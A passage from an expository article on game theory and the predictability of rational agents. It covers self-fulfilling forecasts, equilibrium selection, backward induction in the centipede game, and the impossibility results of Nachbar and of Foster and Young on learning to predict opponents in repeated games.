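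Scriven might have tried to avoid the problem by letting the agent calculate without limit and delay its choice until it had finished. No predictor with a fixed limit could then keep up. Lewis and Richardson replied that if the agent can calculate until it finishes, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither would ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Removing the agent's limit would also conflict with Scriven's condition that C must work out the prediction before a deadline.

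Scriven could accept much of this, since his conclusion allows for a predictor that reaches no prediction. He disagrees with Lewis and Richardson about whether the failure to finish is essential. Lewis and Richardson have the stronger case, because a faster predictor could have predicted the same agent. Scriven's proof still shows that a predictor cannot reliably foresee the choice of a contrapredictive agent that has time to copy its calculation, but whether an agent is unpredictable in this way depends on the predictor.

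### Predicting oneself

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future, even if the laws of nature are deterministic. Takács explains that Popper gave a physical reason and a logical one, the latter based on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Popper extended the point to predicting others. Once C learns something about P, what C does depends partly on what P does. To predict C, P must then predict itself, including the forecast it has not yet made.

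Popper took this to show that the universe is not deterministic, but Scriven thought that went too far. Rummens and Cuypers also drew a weaker conclusion than Popper, in a 2010 paper that Takács discusses and disputes. They held that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the same physical universe as the agent, and the agent learns the prediction and acts against it. It would not arise for an observer outside the universe, who could never reveal anything to the agent.

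### Public forecasts that come true

Pollsters and economic forecasters usually have to publish their predictions, so they cannot escape in this way. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. Two papers from 1954 showed that these reactions alone do not make a correct public forecast impossible. Herbert Simon's paper was about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was about the price of a commodity.

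Suppose that when a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, she gets 0.7 − 0.4p. A higher forecast lowers her vote, perhaps because some supporters stay at home when they think she is safe. If the pollster announces 0.7, she gets 0.42. If the pollster announces 0.42 instead, she gets 0.532. The forecast comes true only if p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5.

A prediction like this, which remains true after those it concerns have reacted to it, is a fixed point. One must exist here because the vote changes continuously with the forecast. If the pollster announces 0, the vote cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the pollster announces 1, it cannot be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the vote minus the forecast goes from zero or above to zero or below. Since this difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast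 is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to several quantities at once. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both 1954 papers used the theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists whenever the quantities are bounded and the relations between them are continuous.

A single yes-or-no choice need not have a fixed point. If the only possible forecasts are "yes" and "no", and the agent does the opposite of whichever it hears, neither forecast can be right. Some yes-or-no choices do have fixed points, as with Dr. Psycho's patient, who would make either prediction true.

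Forecasting a probability doesn't remove the difficulty if the agent is strictly rational. Suppose the agent gains by giving the answer forecast as less likely. If p is the announced chance of yes, it says yes whenever p is below one half and no whenever p is above, so the true chance of yes drops from 1 to 0 at one half. At exactly one half the agent is indifferent, and the forecast is correct only if it says yes half the time. An agent that follows a smoothed best response might instead say yes with probability 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of one half would then be correct, although nobody could tell which answer the agent would give.

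Large groups are easier to forecast because each person's change of mind has little effect on the result. If a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, the result moves in steps of one millionth, and some forecast will be right to within about one vote. But if many voters change their minds at the same forecast, the result can still jump by a large amount. Scriven used this possibility against Simon. Some of a candidate's supporters might abandon her once a poll shows her above 50%. If she would get 55% after a forecast of 50% or less, and 45% after any higher forecast, every forecast is wrong. But if she would otherwise get 60% and this reaction loses her only 5 points, a forecast of 55% will be right.

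Scriven also noted that the pollster's success depends on knowing two things that the voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast, and how forecasts change their votes. A single voter who found out both might be able to spoil a forecast of the exact percentage, though not one that allowed a margin of a few votes.

Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. They did not claim that private prediction is possible. Even if a correct public forecast exists, Palacio-Vera notes that finding it in their model requires knowing every equation, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically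 correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Publishing a forecast sometimes makes prediction easier. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone in a group is of the second type, a public forecast can be correct when everybody believes it, even if no correct private forecast was possible. People learn from the forecast what to expect of each other, and then act as it described.

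A forecaster can deal with jumps by randomising the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who doesn't initially know how people react can learn to make randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people's reactions change with the forecast. The earlier agent, for example, says yes when the announced chance of yes is below one half and no when it is above. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin each round to choose between announcing 49% and 51%, then over many rounds the forecasts will average about 50% and the agent will say yes about half the time.

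Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass much stricter tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the example, the agent says yes whenever the forecaster announces 49% and no whenever the forecaster announces 51%. Each forecast is off by 51 percentage points, yet a listener who knew how the agent reacts could use it to predict the answer with certainty.

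## Games with more than one rational solution

Holmes and Scriven's agent are hard to predict because they gain by surprising somebody. Other players would willingly announce their plans, but an observer may still be unable to work them out from the payoffs. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road in a place with no traffic rules. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Because these two solutions are equally good for both drivers, neither can work out from the payoffs which side the other will choose, even though neither has anything to hide.

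### Chicken

The difficulty is greater when the players prefer different solutions. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each must swerve or go straight.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann expects Bob to swerve, she gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving. If she expects him to go straight, she gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Bob faces the same payoffs. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, and in each, one player goes straight and the other swerves.

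The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If Bob goes straight with probability p, Ann expects 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p from swerving and 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p from going straight. These payoffs are equal when p is one half, and the same calculation gives Ann's probability. If each goes straight half the time, they crash in a quarter of plays and both swerve in another quarter. Each gets 2 on average.

In Matching Pennies, an observer who expects equilibrium play can at least calculate the odds of each move. Chicken has three equilibria, so the same observer has to choose among three forecasts: Ann will certainly go straight, she will certainly swerve, or she is equally likely to do either.

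If a theory uses only the payoffs, it has to select the mixed equilibrium, because the payoffs are symmetric and this is the only equilibrium in which Ann and Bob use the same strategy. But the mixed equilibrium gives each of them an expected payoff of 2, whereas taking turns to swerve would give each an average of 2.5. Both would gain from a rule based on something outside the payoff table, such as who reached the road first. Following the rule would be rational for each if they expected the other to follow it.

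*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes another way to reach the mixed solution. Members of a large population meet at random and play a similar game, and strategies that earn more than average become more common. The population ends up evenly split between the two strategies, so an observer can forecast how often each will occur. This result applies to populations that adapt by imitation or natural selection, and it doesn't show that two rational players who meet once would choose each strategy with equal probability.

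### Rationalisable strategies

Without assuming equilibrium, an observer could ask which strategies rationality alone excludes. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently answered this question by defining a set of strategies they call rationalisable.

A rational player takes only actions that are best responses to some belief about the opponent. If Ann knows that Bob is rational, she must give zero probability to any action that could never be a best response for him. If she also knows that he knows she is rational, she must rule out any action that he could justify only by expecting her to be irrational. Common knowledge of rationality adds a further condition of this kind at every level. A strategy is rationalisable if a player can justify it with beliefs that meet all these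 conditions.

In two-player games, the rationalizable strategies are those that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. With three or more players, Bernheim's definition can exclude more strategies, because he assumes each player treats the opponents' choices as independent.

In Matching Pennies, both actions are rationalisable for both players, so all four outcomes remain possible. Row can show heads because she expects Col to show heads. Col would show heads if he expected Row to show tails, Row would show tails if she expected Col to show tails, and Col would show tails if he expected Row to show heads. This cycle of beliefs can repeat forever without either player supposing that anyone is irrational.

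All four outcomes remain possible in Chicken too, including the crash. Ann and Bob can both go straight because each expects the other to swerve.

Even a game with only one equilibrium can be hard to predict. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player has four actions, and in the only equilibrium both take their second action and get 3. Common knowledge of rationality rules out only each player's fourth action. The first and third actions form a cycle of best responses, as in Matching Pennies. If the players use only those actions and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, more than in equilibrium.

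Bernheim also describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which the chain of beliefs never repeats. Two players each name a positive integer. The lower number wins, and equal numbers are a draw. The only number that can never lose is 1. But 7 is a best response for a player who is certain that the opponent will name 8. The opponent could name 8 because she expects 9, and so on without end. If the player gave even a tiny probability to every number, 1 would be the only best response. Bernheim agrees that naming 7 is implausible, but he does not think it strictly irrational, since a player can be certain of something unlikely without contradicting herself.

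Bernheim proved that, in a broad class of games where players choose from a continuous range, players have infinitely many rationalisable strategies whenever the game has more than one equilibrium. He considered this a severe problem for using the theory to make predictions.

### What players must know to reach an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what has to be true, besides rationality, for players to be in equilibrium. They use "conjecture" for the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and the other's conjecture, which are the same conditions that made Holmes's and Moriarty's beliefs consistent. None of this has to be common knowledge.

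To prove this, suppose Bob's conjecture gives some probability to Ann going straight. Bob knows Ann's payoffs, her conjecture about him, and that she is rational, so going straight must be a best response to her conjecture. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might take, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

With three or more players, these conditions are not enough. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while Matt, whose choice doesn't affect them, decides whether to bet on the result. The bet pays him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't, and declining it pays him 2. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines. But Matt may have evidence that makes him 75% sure the coins will match, even though he can't tell which side either player will show. The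 bet is then worth 2.25, so he takes it. Rationality is common knowledge, each player knows exactly what the other two believe, and all three agree that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but their beliefs are not an equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger prove that two further conditions close this gap. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, which means their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Further examples show that the theorem fails if either condition is dropped.

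Knowing what someone else believes is a strong requirement, but Aumann and Brandenburger think it is sometimes met. A woman buying a car may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and may have seen the statistics herself. She then knows what he expects her to do. They add that they don't want to make too much of this story.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. In Chicken, its conditions hold if Ann is certain that Bob will swerve and Bob is certain that Ann will go straight. They also hold if the two swap beliefs, or if each thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. An observer who knew what Ann believed could predict her choice without the theorem, except in the last case, where she is indifferent.

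### Repeated games

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times and see the earlier results. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition can make the players much harder to predict for an observer who relies on payoffs and the assumption of equilibrium.

In that game, Ann and Bob each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. After every round, they play again with probability d. Both plan to cooperate until somebody defects, and to defect in every round after that. If Ann keeps cooperating, she expects a total of 3/(1 − d). If she defects now, she gets 4 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d is one third or more, so these plans are then an equilibrium. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever d is.

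There are many others, and some are unfair. Ann could cooperate in every round while Bob cooperates only in every second round, with both defecting for good if either departs from this pattern. Ann then averages 1.5 per round and Bob 3.5. If d is at least about 0.77, Ann does better to keep to the pattern than to defect, because defecting would leave her with 1 in every later round.

The folk theorem states the general result. If the game is likely enough to continue, players can get a given set of average payoffs in equilibrium as long as some pattern of play produces those averages and each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. Some versions have technical exceptions with three or more players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, so an observer who is sure of equilibrium play can rule out averages below 1, but can't say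 whether either player will cooperate in the first round. In the one-shot game, the observer could predict both actions with certainty from the payoffs.

### Ways of choosing an equilibrium

Game theorists have proposed several ways to reduce the number of solutions. Such a proposal makes rational agents easier to predict only if they have reason to follow it. That reason may come from rationality itself or from something else the players share.

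#### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people coordinate on whatever solution stands out to them, which he called a focal point. In his best-known example, two people must meet in New York City but have no way to agree on a place. According to Bernheim, people from similar backgrounds generally succeed. Natives go to Grand Central Station, and tourists go to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows where the other would usually go, no single place stands out.

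Rationality doesn't explain why Ann or Bob goes to the station. Ann has a reason to go there only if she expects Bob to. The station's fame matters to her only if she thinks it will influence Bob, and it should influence him only if he thinks it will influence her. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, concludes that standard game theory cannot explain how people choose focal points, although they do it easily. An observer who knows the players' backgrounds may therefore predict them very well, but cannot do so from their payoffs and rationality alone.

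#### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, a 1988 book by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, sets out a procedure for picking one equilibrium in any finite game from its mathematical structure alone, without relying on shared culture. Two of its criteria can conflict, as they do in a version of the stag hunt described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this game, two hunters can catch a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

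| | Bob hunts deer | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts deer** | 100, 100 | 1, 99 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 99, 1 | 99, 99 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt deer, and another for both to hunt hare. The deer equilibrium is better for both players, so it payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium. But hunting deer is a best response for Ann only if she thinks Bob is at least 98/99 likely to hunt deer too. If she thought he was equally likely to do either, her expected payoff would be 50.5 from hunting deer and 99 from hunting hare. Hunting hare is therefore much safer, and the hare equilibrium risk-dominates the deer equilibrium.

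Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects the deer. In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that used risk dominance instead, so it selects the hare. The two theories therefore give opposite forecasts for the same rational players.

Colman argues that payoff dominance, though appealing, lacks a rational justification. Ann should hunt deer only if she is almost certain that Bob will. Knowing that they would both benefit from hunting deer doesn't make her certain unless she already expects Bob to act on that benefit. Talking beforehand may help, because each can reassure the other. Bernheim points out that even then, a player could rationally break an agreement if she thought the other player expected her to break it and would therefore break it too. He thought this possible but unlikely.

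The theory's recommendations are also odd when the payoffs are symmetric between the players or between their options. In Chicken, it selects the mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers crash a quarter of the time. If two people could meet at any of ten places with the same payoffs, under the theory they would choose at random and meet one time in ten. The theory ignores the names of the places, which people use to find each other.

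A theory that selects one equilibrium would predict well if all the players followed it and expected each other to do so. The same is true of a theory that selects a different equilibrium, so either theory's success would depend on a shared convention. In some models of idealised reasoners, the equilibrium is chosen by a reflective oracle, which is a device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it. Bernheim held that any technique for isolating one equilibrium would be "a psychological hypothesis rather than a characterization of rationality", and this seems to apply to Harsanyi and Selten's theory.

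#### Team reasoning

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the idea that players sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A player who reasons this way finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and does her part in it. In the stag hunt, two players who reason this way both hunt the stag.

Team reasoning involves more than caring about the other player. Suppose Ann and Bob each wanted only to maximise the sum of their payoffs. They would get 200 if both hunted deer, 198 if both hunted hare, and 100 if they did different things. If Ann expected Bob to hunt hare, she would still do better to hunt hare herself, so both outcomes would remain equilibria. Players who use team reasoning rule out the worse equilibrium because they compare combinations of actions, not just their own options.

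Team reasoning can conflict with strict rationality because it selects the combination with the highest total. In Chicken, that combination is for both players to swerve, but a strictly rational Ann who expected Bob to swerve would go straight and get 4 instead of 3. Team reasoning therefore replaces the rule that an agent always takes its own best option. It also works only if the players see themselves as a team and expect the others to do so, which can't be inferred from their payoffs. Even a perfect team would need something like a focal point to choose between Grand Central Station and the Empire State Building.

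### Backward induction

The folk theorem applies when the players don't know which round will be the last. If Ann and Bob know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times, they have no reason to cooperate in round 100, because nothing comes after it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning continues back to round 1. Reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning is called backward induction. It seems to give a single forecast for a game with many possible histories.

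The usual test case is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) describes a four-move version in which Ann and Bob take turns to stop the game or let it continue.

| Move | Who chooses | Ann's payoff if the game stops here | Bob's payoff if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |

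If nobody stops, Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5.

At move 4, Bob would stop, because he gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing. At move 3, Ann would therefore stop and get 4, because continuing would give her 3. At move 2, Bob would stop and get 4, because continuing would give him 3. At move 1, Ann can expect only 1 if she continues, so she stops and gets 2, and Bob gets 1. Both would have done better if the game had reached move 3.

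Ann's decision depends on what Bob would do if she continued. But according to the argument, no rational player continues at move 1. If she did, Bob would have to explain a move he had been certain she would not make. He might conclude that Ann isn't rational, or that she doubts whether he is.

This could change his choice. If he stops at move 2, he gets 4. If he continues, he gets 3 if Ann stops at move 3, and 6 if she continues and he then stops. Continuing is better for him if he thinks she is more than one-third likely to continue again. A rational Ann might therefore continue at move 1 to look irrational, while planning to stop at move 3. This plan gives her 4 if Bob continues and 1 if he stops, so on average it beats the 2 she gets by stopping at move 1 if he is more than one-third likely to continue. But if Bob saw through the plan, he would expect her to stop at move 3 and would stop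 at move 2.

#### Aumann's defence

Aumann defended the argument in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that if rationality is common knowledge in a game where players move in turn and see every earlier move, play follows the backward induction path. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that the theorem covers a natural class of such games, in which backward induction gives a unique outcome.

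In Aumann's model, each player has a strategy that specifies an action for every move, including moves that the game never reaches. Each player knows their own strategy but may be unsure of the other's. A player counts as rational if, at each of their moves, there is no other strategy that they know would give them more from that point on. Bob's strategy must therefore be to stop at move 4. Because rationality is common knowledge, Ann knows this, so her strategy must be to stop at move 3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to move 1.

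The theorem concerns what the players know at the start. If Ann continues at move 1, then rationality was not common knowledge. Samet (2005) explains in *Counterfactuals in wonderland* that players don't deviate in this model because each knows that if they left the backward induction path, everyone would follow backward induction from the next move onwards. Ann therefore knows that Bob would stop at move 2, even after he saw her do something he had thought impossible.

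#### The objections

Ken Binmore had questioned backward induction in 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he accepts that Aumann's premises lead to his conclusion, but objects that the model leaves out what matters. A rational player stays on the backward-induction path because of what would happen if she left it. Leaving would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore. A useful model must therefore describe irrational as well as rational behaviour.

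Binmore also points to a second equilibrium in a three-move centipede. The first player stops at once, but the second player would have continued with probability one third. This leaves the first player indifferent, so continuing would have been just as rational. The same probability makes Ann indifferent in the four-move game. If Bob would continue at move 2 one time in three, and Ann plans to continue and then stop at move 3, she gets 4 one third of the time and 1 otherwise. That averages 2, the same as she gets by stopping immediately.

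Philip Reny argued that in games like the centipede, players cannot have common knowledge of rationality at every point the game could reach. If the argument for stopping at move 1 is sound, then reaching move 2 shows that somebody was irrational or had doubts about somebody else, so that common knowledge is missing at the moves where backward induction needs it.

Cristina Bicchieri argued in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) that the players need less knowledge than theorists had assumed, and that more knowledge can lead to contradictions. In the four-move game, Bob will stop at move 2 if he is rational, knows that Ann is rational, and knows that she knows he is rational. If Ann continued at move 1, he could suppose that she didn't realise how much he knew about her, keep his other beliefs, and stop. But if he also knew that she did realise it, he could not explain her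 move without contradicting something he knew. Ann stops at move 1 as long as she knows that Bob has the more limited knowledge.

Aumann's 1998 paper replies to one part of this criticism. He shows that Ann will stop the centipede game at move 1 if the players have common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the moves the game actually reaches. Suppose that under this assumption the game could get as far as move 3 and no further, where Ann would stop and Bob would get 3. Bob would have known this at move 2 and could have stopped for 4, so he would not have let the game reach move 3. The same argument rules out every stopping point after move 1. John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz defend backward induction in a similar way in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999). They assume only that the players begin with a common belief in rationality and keep it until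 somebody makes an irrational move.

These arguments seem sound, and they support the forecast that Ann will stop at move 1. But they don't answer Binmore's complaint that the forecast doesn't refer to what Ann thinks would happen if she continued. They also depend on more than both players being rational. If Ann is rational but thinks Bob is more than one-third likely to continue, she continues, as people in experiments often do.

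Other theorists have tried to specify what players believe after a surprise. Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, show that backward induction requires each player to know only that the players will be rational at later moves, whatever happened at earlier ones. Bonanno (2014) uses a related condition called common belief in future rationality. On these accounts, if Ann continued, Bob would treat her move as a slip with no bearing on what she would do next.

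That is one consistent way to interpret a surprise, but rationality doesn't require it, and it becomes harder to accept as the game gets longer. In a centipede game with 100 moves, a player who had seen the opponent continue 40 times would still have to expect the opponent to stop at the next opportunity. A player who learned from those 40 moves would expect the opponent to continue, and might continue too.

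## Learning to predict an opponent from past play

A player who has watched an opponent continue a centipede game 40 times has evidence about how that opponent plays, which the payoffs alone did not provide. In a repeated game, both players collect such evidence. For example, two drivers who cannot tell from the payoffs which side of the road to use might be able to tell after meeting a few times.

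A forecast here gives probabilities for the opponent's next action, so 50% heads is a perfect forecast of someone about to toss a fair coin. A player learns to predict an opponent when the player's forecasts come close to the opponent's real probabilities and stay close.

Fictitious play is a simple learning rule that George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player expects the opponent to choose each action about as often as in the past, and plays a best response to that forecast.

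### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using. After each round, the player raises the probability of the strategies that made the opponent's latest move more likely. For example, suppose Row is 99% sure that Col tosses a fair coin every round, and thinks there is a 1% chance that he alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. In fact, Col alternates. Each move he makes would be certain if he were alternating and 50% likely if he were tossing a coin, so each round doubles the odds that he is alternating. After 10 rounds Row is 91% sure that Col is alternating, and after 20 rounds more than 99.9% sure.

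In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will, with probability one, learn to predict each other's play if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that each player initially gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent really uses. Since the players also best respond to their forecasts, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

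*Belief Learning*, a survey article on these models, explains that the players may still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. If Ann always cooperates because she believes Bob would punish her for defecting, she never finds out whether he would. An observer also can't tell from the theorem which equilibrium to expect, and the folk theorem allows a great many.

The grain of truth condition is harder to meet than the example suggests, because Row happened to put her 1% on exactly the right strategy. An infinitely repeated game has so many strategies that a player can consider all of them possible and still give each one a probability of zero. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) also points out a circularity. Ann's strategy depends on what she believes about Bob, so Bob's beliefs must allow for her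 beliefs about him, which must allow for his beliefs about her. Many natural-looking beliefs lack a grain of truth, although some constructions for idealised reasoners supply one.

### Best responses that nobody expected

Suppose Row and Col play Matching Pennies repeatedly, and each is certain that the other tosses a coin every round. Neither knows the bias of the other's coin, and each considers every bias equally likely at first. After seeing h heads in t rounds, each predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2). If the opponent really did toss such a coin, this forecast would converge to the coin's true probability of heads.

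But strictly rational players with these beliefs don't toss coins. Row shows the side she thinks Col is more likely to show, and Col shows the side he thinks Row is less likely to show. They do this even if they care about future rounds, because each thinks nothing can influence the other's coin. They are in effect using fictitious play. If both show heads when they are indifferent, Row shows heads 3 times, then tails 7 times, then heads 11 times, and so on, with each run four rounds longer than the last. Just before the seventh tails in a row, Col still gives tails only a 64% chance, because he assumes Row isn't responding to what he does.

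Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem is common. In many repeated games, if players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which *Econometrica* published in 2005, gives a more general version. It considers the set of strategies that each player thinks the other might use, and asks for three things:

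- **Learnability:** if the players use any strategies from these sets, they learn to predict each other.
- **Diversity:** if a set contains a strategy, it also contains certain simple variations on it.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response that the opponent thought possible.

Nachbar proved that in a large class of games, no beliefs are learnable, diverse and consistent at once. The coin-toss beliefs lack only consistency. The same is true if each player believes the other remembers at most the last k rounds, because a best response then requires a memory longer than k, according to *Belief Learning*. If each expects the other to use a strategy that a computer could carry out, the best response may be impossible for any computer to carry out.

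The proof pairs each strategy with what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Suppose Row follows a fixed rule that determines her move after every history. The rule's evil twin is a strategy in which Col works out Row's next move and shows the other side. If Row learned to predict this opponent, she would see that she would lose every round with her rule and would want to abandon it. So if Row thinks the evil twin is possible, and could learn to predict it, her rule is not a best response to her beliefs. Diversity ensures that the sets contain enough evil twins to rule out every strategy in this way.

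A player can't guarantee accurate forecasts by treating every opposing strategy as possible. For any forecasting method Row uses, Col has a strategy that shows tails whenever Row thinks heads is at least as likely as tails, and shows heads otherwise. Row's forecasts against this strategy are always off by at least 50 percentage points.

### The ice cream and the milk shake

Nachbar's argument concerns Bayesian players with diverse beliefs. Foster and Young instead assume that neither player knows the other's payoffs, and they put no restrictions on the players' initial beliefs or on how they learn from observed actions.

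In their example, A and B play Matching Pennies once a day for prizes:

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a Coke |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

If the prize were always a dollar, and each player's utility rose in proportion to money, both could work out the equilibrium and would expect each other to show heads or tails with equal probability. But neither player knows how much the other enjoys these prizes, and the indifference condition makes the equilibrium probability that A shows heads depend on B's tastes.

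Assume first that both players care only about today's prize. B has alternated between tails and heads for the first ten days, so A expects tails next. A wants to match, so he shows tails for certain. But if B predicts A well, she expects tails and shows heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Whenever both players choose a side for certain, one of them loses, and the loser would have chosen the other side if they had forecast well. Both can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them is about to randomise.

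Suppose B is the one who randomises. Her two options must then be exactly equal. Foster and Young suppose that the ten-day record leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. If u is B's utility, she is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink Coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake).

The left side is B's expected payoff from showing heads, and the right side is her expected payoff from showing tails. They are equal only if her preference for drinking a Coke over buying a cone is exactly 873/127 (about 6.874) times as strong as her preference for eating chips over buying a shake. If the ratio were 6.88, she would certainly show tails, and if it were 6.87, she would certainly show heads.

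There is no reason for B's tastes to satisfy this equation. If each of her utilities could be any number within some interval, the probability that they have exactly the required ratio is zero. There are about a million possible ten-day records, and each leads to one forecast and one equation. Later days add more equations, but they can still all be put in a numbered list, so the probability that B's tastes satisfy even one of them is also zero. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn mixed equilibria.

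The argument requires that B's forecast not depend on her own tastes. Otherwise, she might always happen to make the one forecast that leaves her indifferent. Foster and Young rule this out because A doesn't know B's tastes, and B can't infer anything about A's tastes from her own. Anything A has learned about B comes from the record both can see.

The same reasoning applies to A, so neither player ever randomises, and at least one of them forecasts badly every day. If the stakes are nearly equal, the day's loser must have given the winner's choice a chance of about 50% or less, even though the winner was certain to make it.

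### Foster and Young's theorem

The theorem extends this conclusion to players who care about the future. It starts from a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, in which every equilibrium is fully mixed, meaning that each player uses every action with positive probability. Matching Pennies is one such game. Each payoff is then changed by a small random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. These amounts stay the same throughout the repeated game. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs.

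The players are perfectly rational and forecast each other using only the actions they have observed. They may be short-sighted or patient, so each player's discount factor, the weight given to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, can be any number that is at least 0 and less than 1. If λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

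Let p be a player's forecast of the probability that the opponent will take a certain action in a given round, and let q be the actual probability. The player learns to predict if the average of (p − q)² over all rounds so far approaches zero as the game continues. This allows some bad forecasts as long as they become rare. For example, a player whose forecasts are off by 0.5 only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has learned to predict. If the forecasts are off by 0.5 in one round out of every ten forever, the average stays near 0.025, so the player has not learned. Foster and Young conclude that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", but their theorem doesn't establish how large this fraction is.

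Patient players make the proof harder. They might respond predictably to each other's past moves without randomising. If they do randomise, the condition for indifference is more complicated than the equation for B, because each choice affects later rounds. For Matching Pennies, the proof assumes that both players learn to predict and derives a contradiction in four steps.

1. If both learn to predict, then at some point there must be a long stretch of rounds in which both are very likely to forecast almost correctly.
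2. During this stretch, neither can expect to gain much. Each can get an average of about zero by tossing a fair coin every round. Since their payoffs almost cancel out and their forecasts are almost right, neither can expect much more than that.
3. Both must therefore be randomising throughout the stretch. If one were almost certain to show heads, the other would foresee it, win that round, and toss a fair coin from then on. This would bring a larger gain than the second step allows.
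4. A player who randomises throughout must be indifferent between showing heads in every round of the stretch and showing tails in every round. If the stretch is long enough, the difference between these two plans rises steadily as the payoffs for heads rise, so it is zero for at most one level of those payoffs. The probability of having exactly that level is zero.

Foster and Young also extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed random amounts. Because normal distributions have no upper or lower limit, there is always some chance that these amounts turn the game into one like Matching Pennies. The failure then has a positive probability, though it may be very small. If tiny random amounts of this kind were added to the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting would almost always remain dominant, and rational players would have nothing to learn unless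 they were patient.

### Who can still predict

The theorem rules out two players who both learn to predict each other. One player could still forecast well while the other kept losing.

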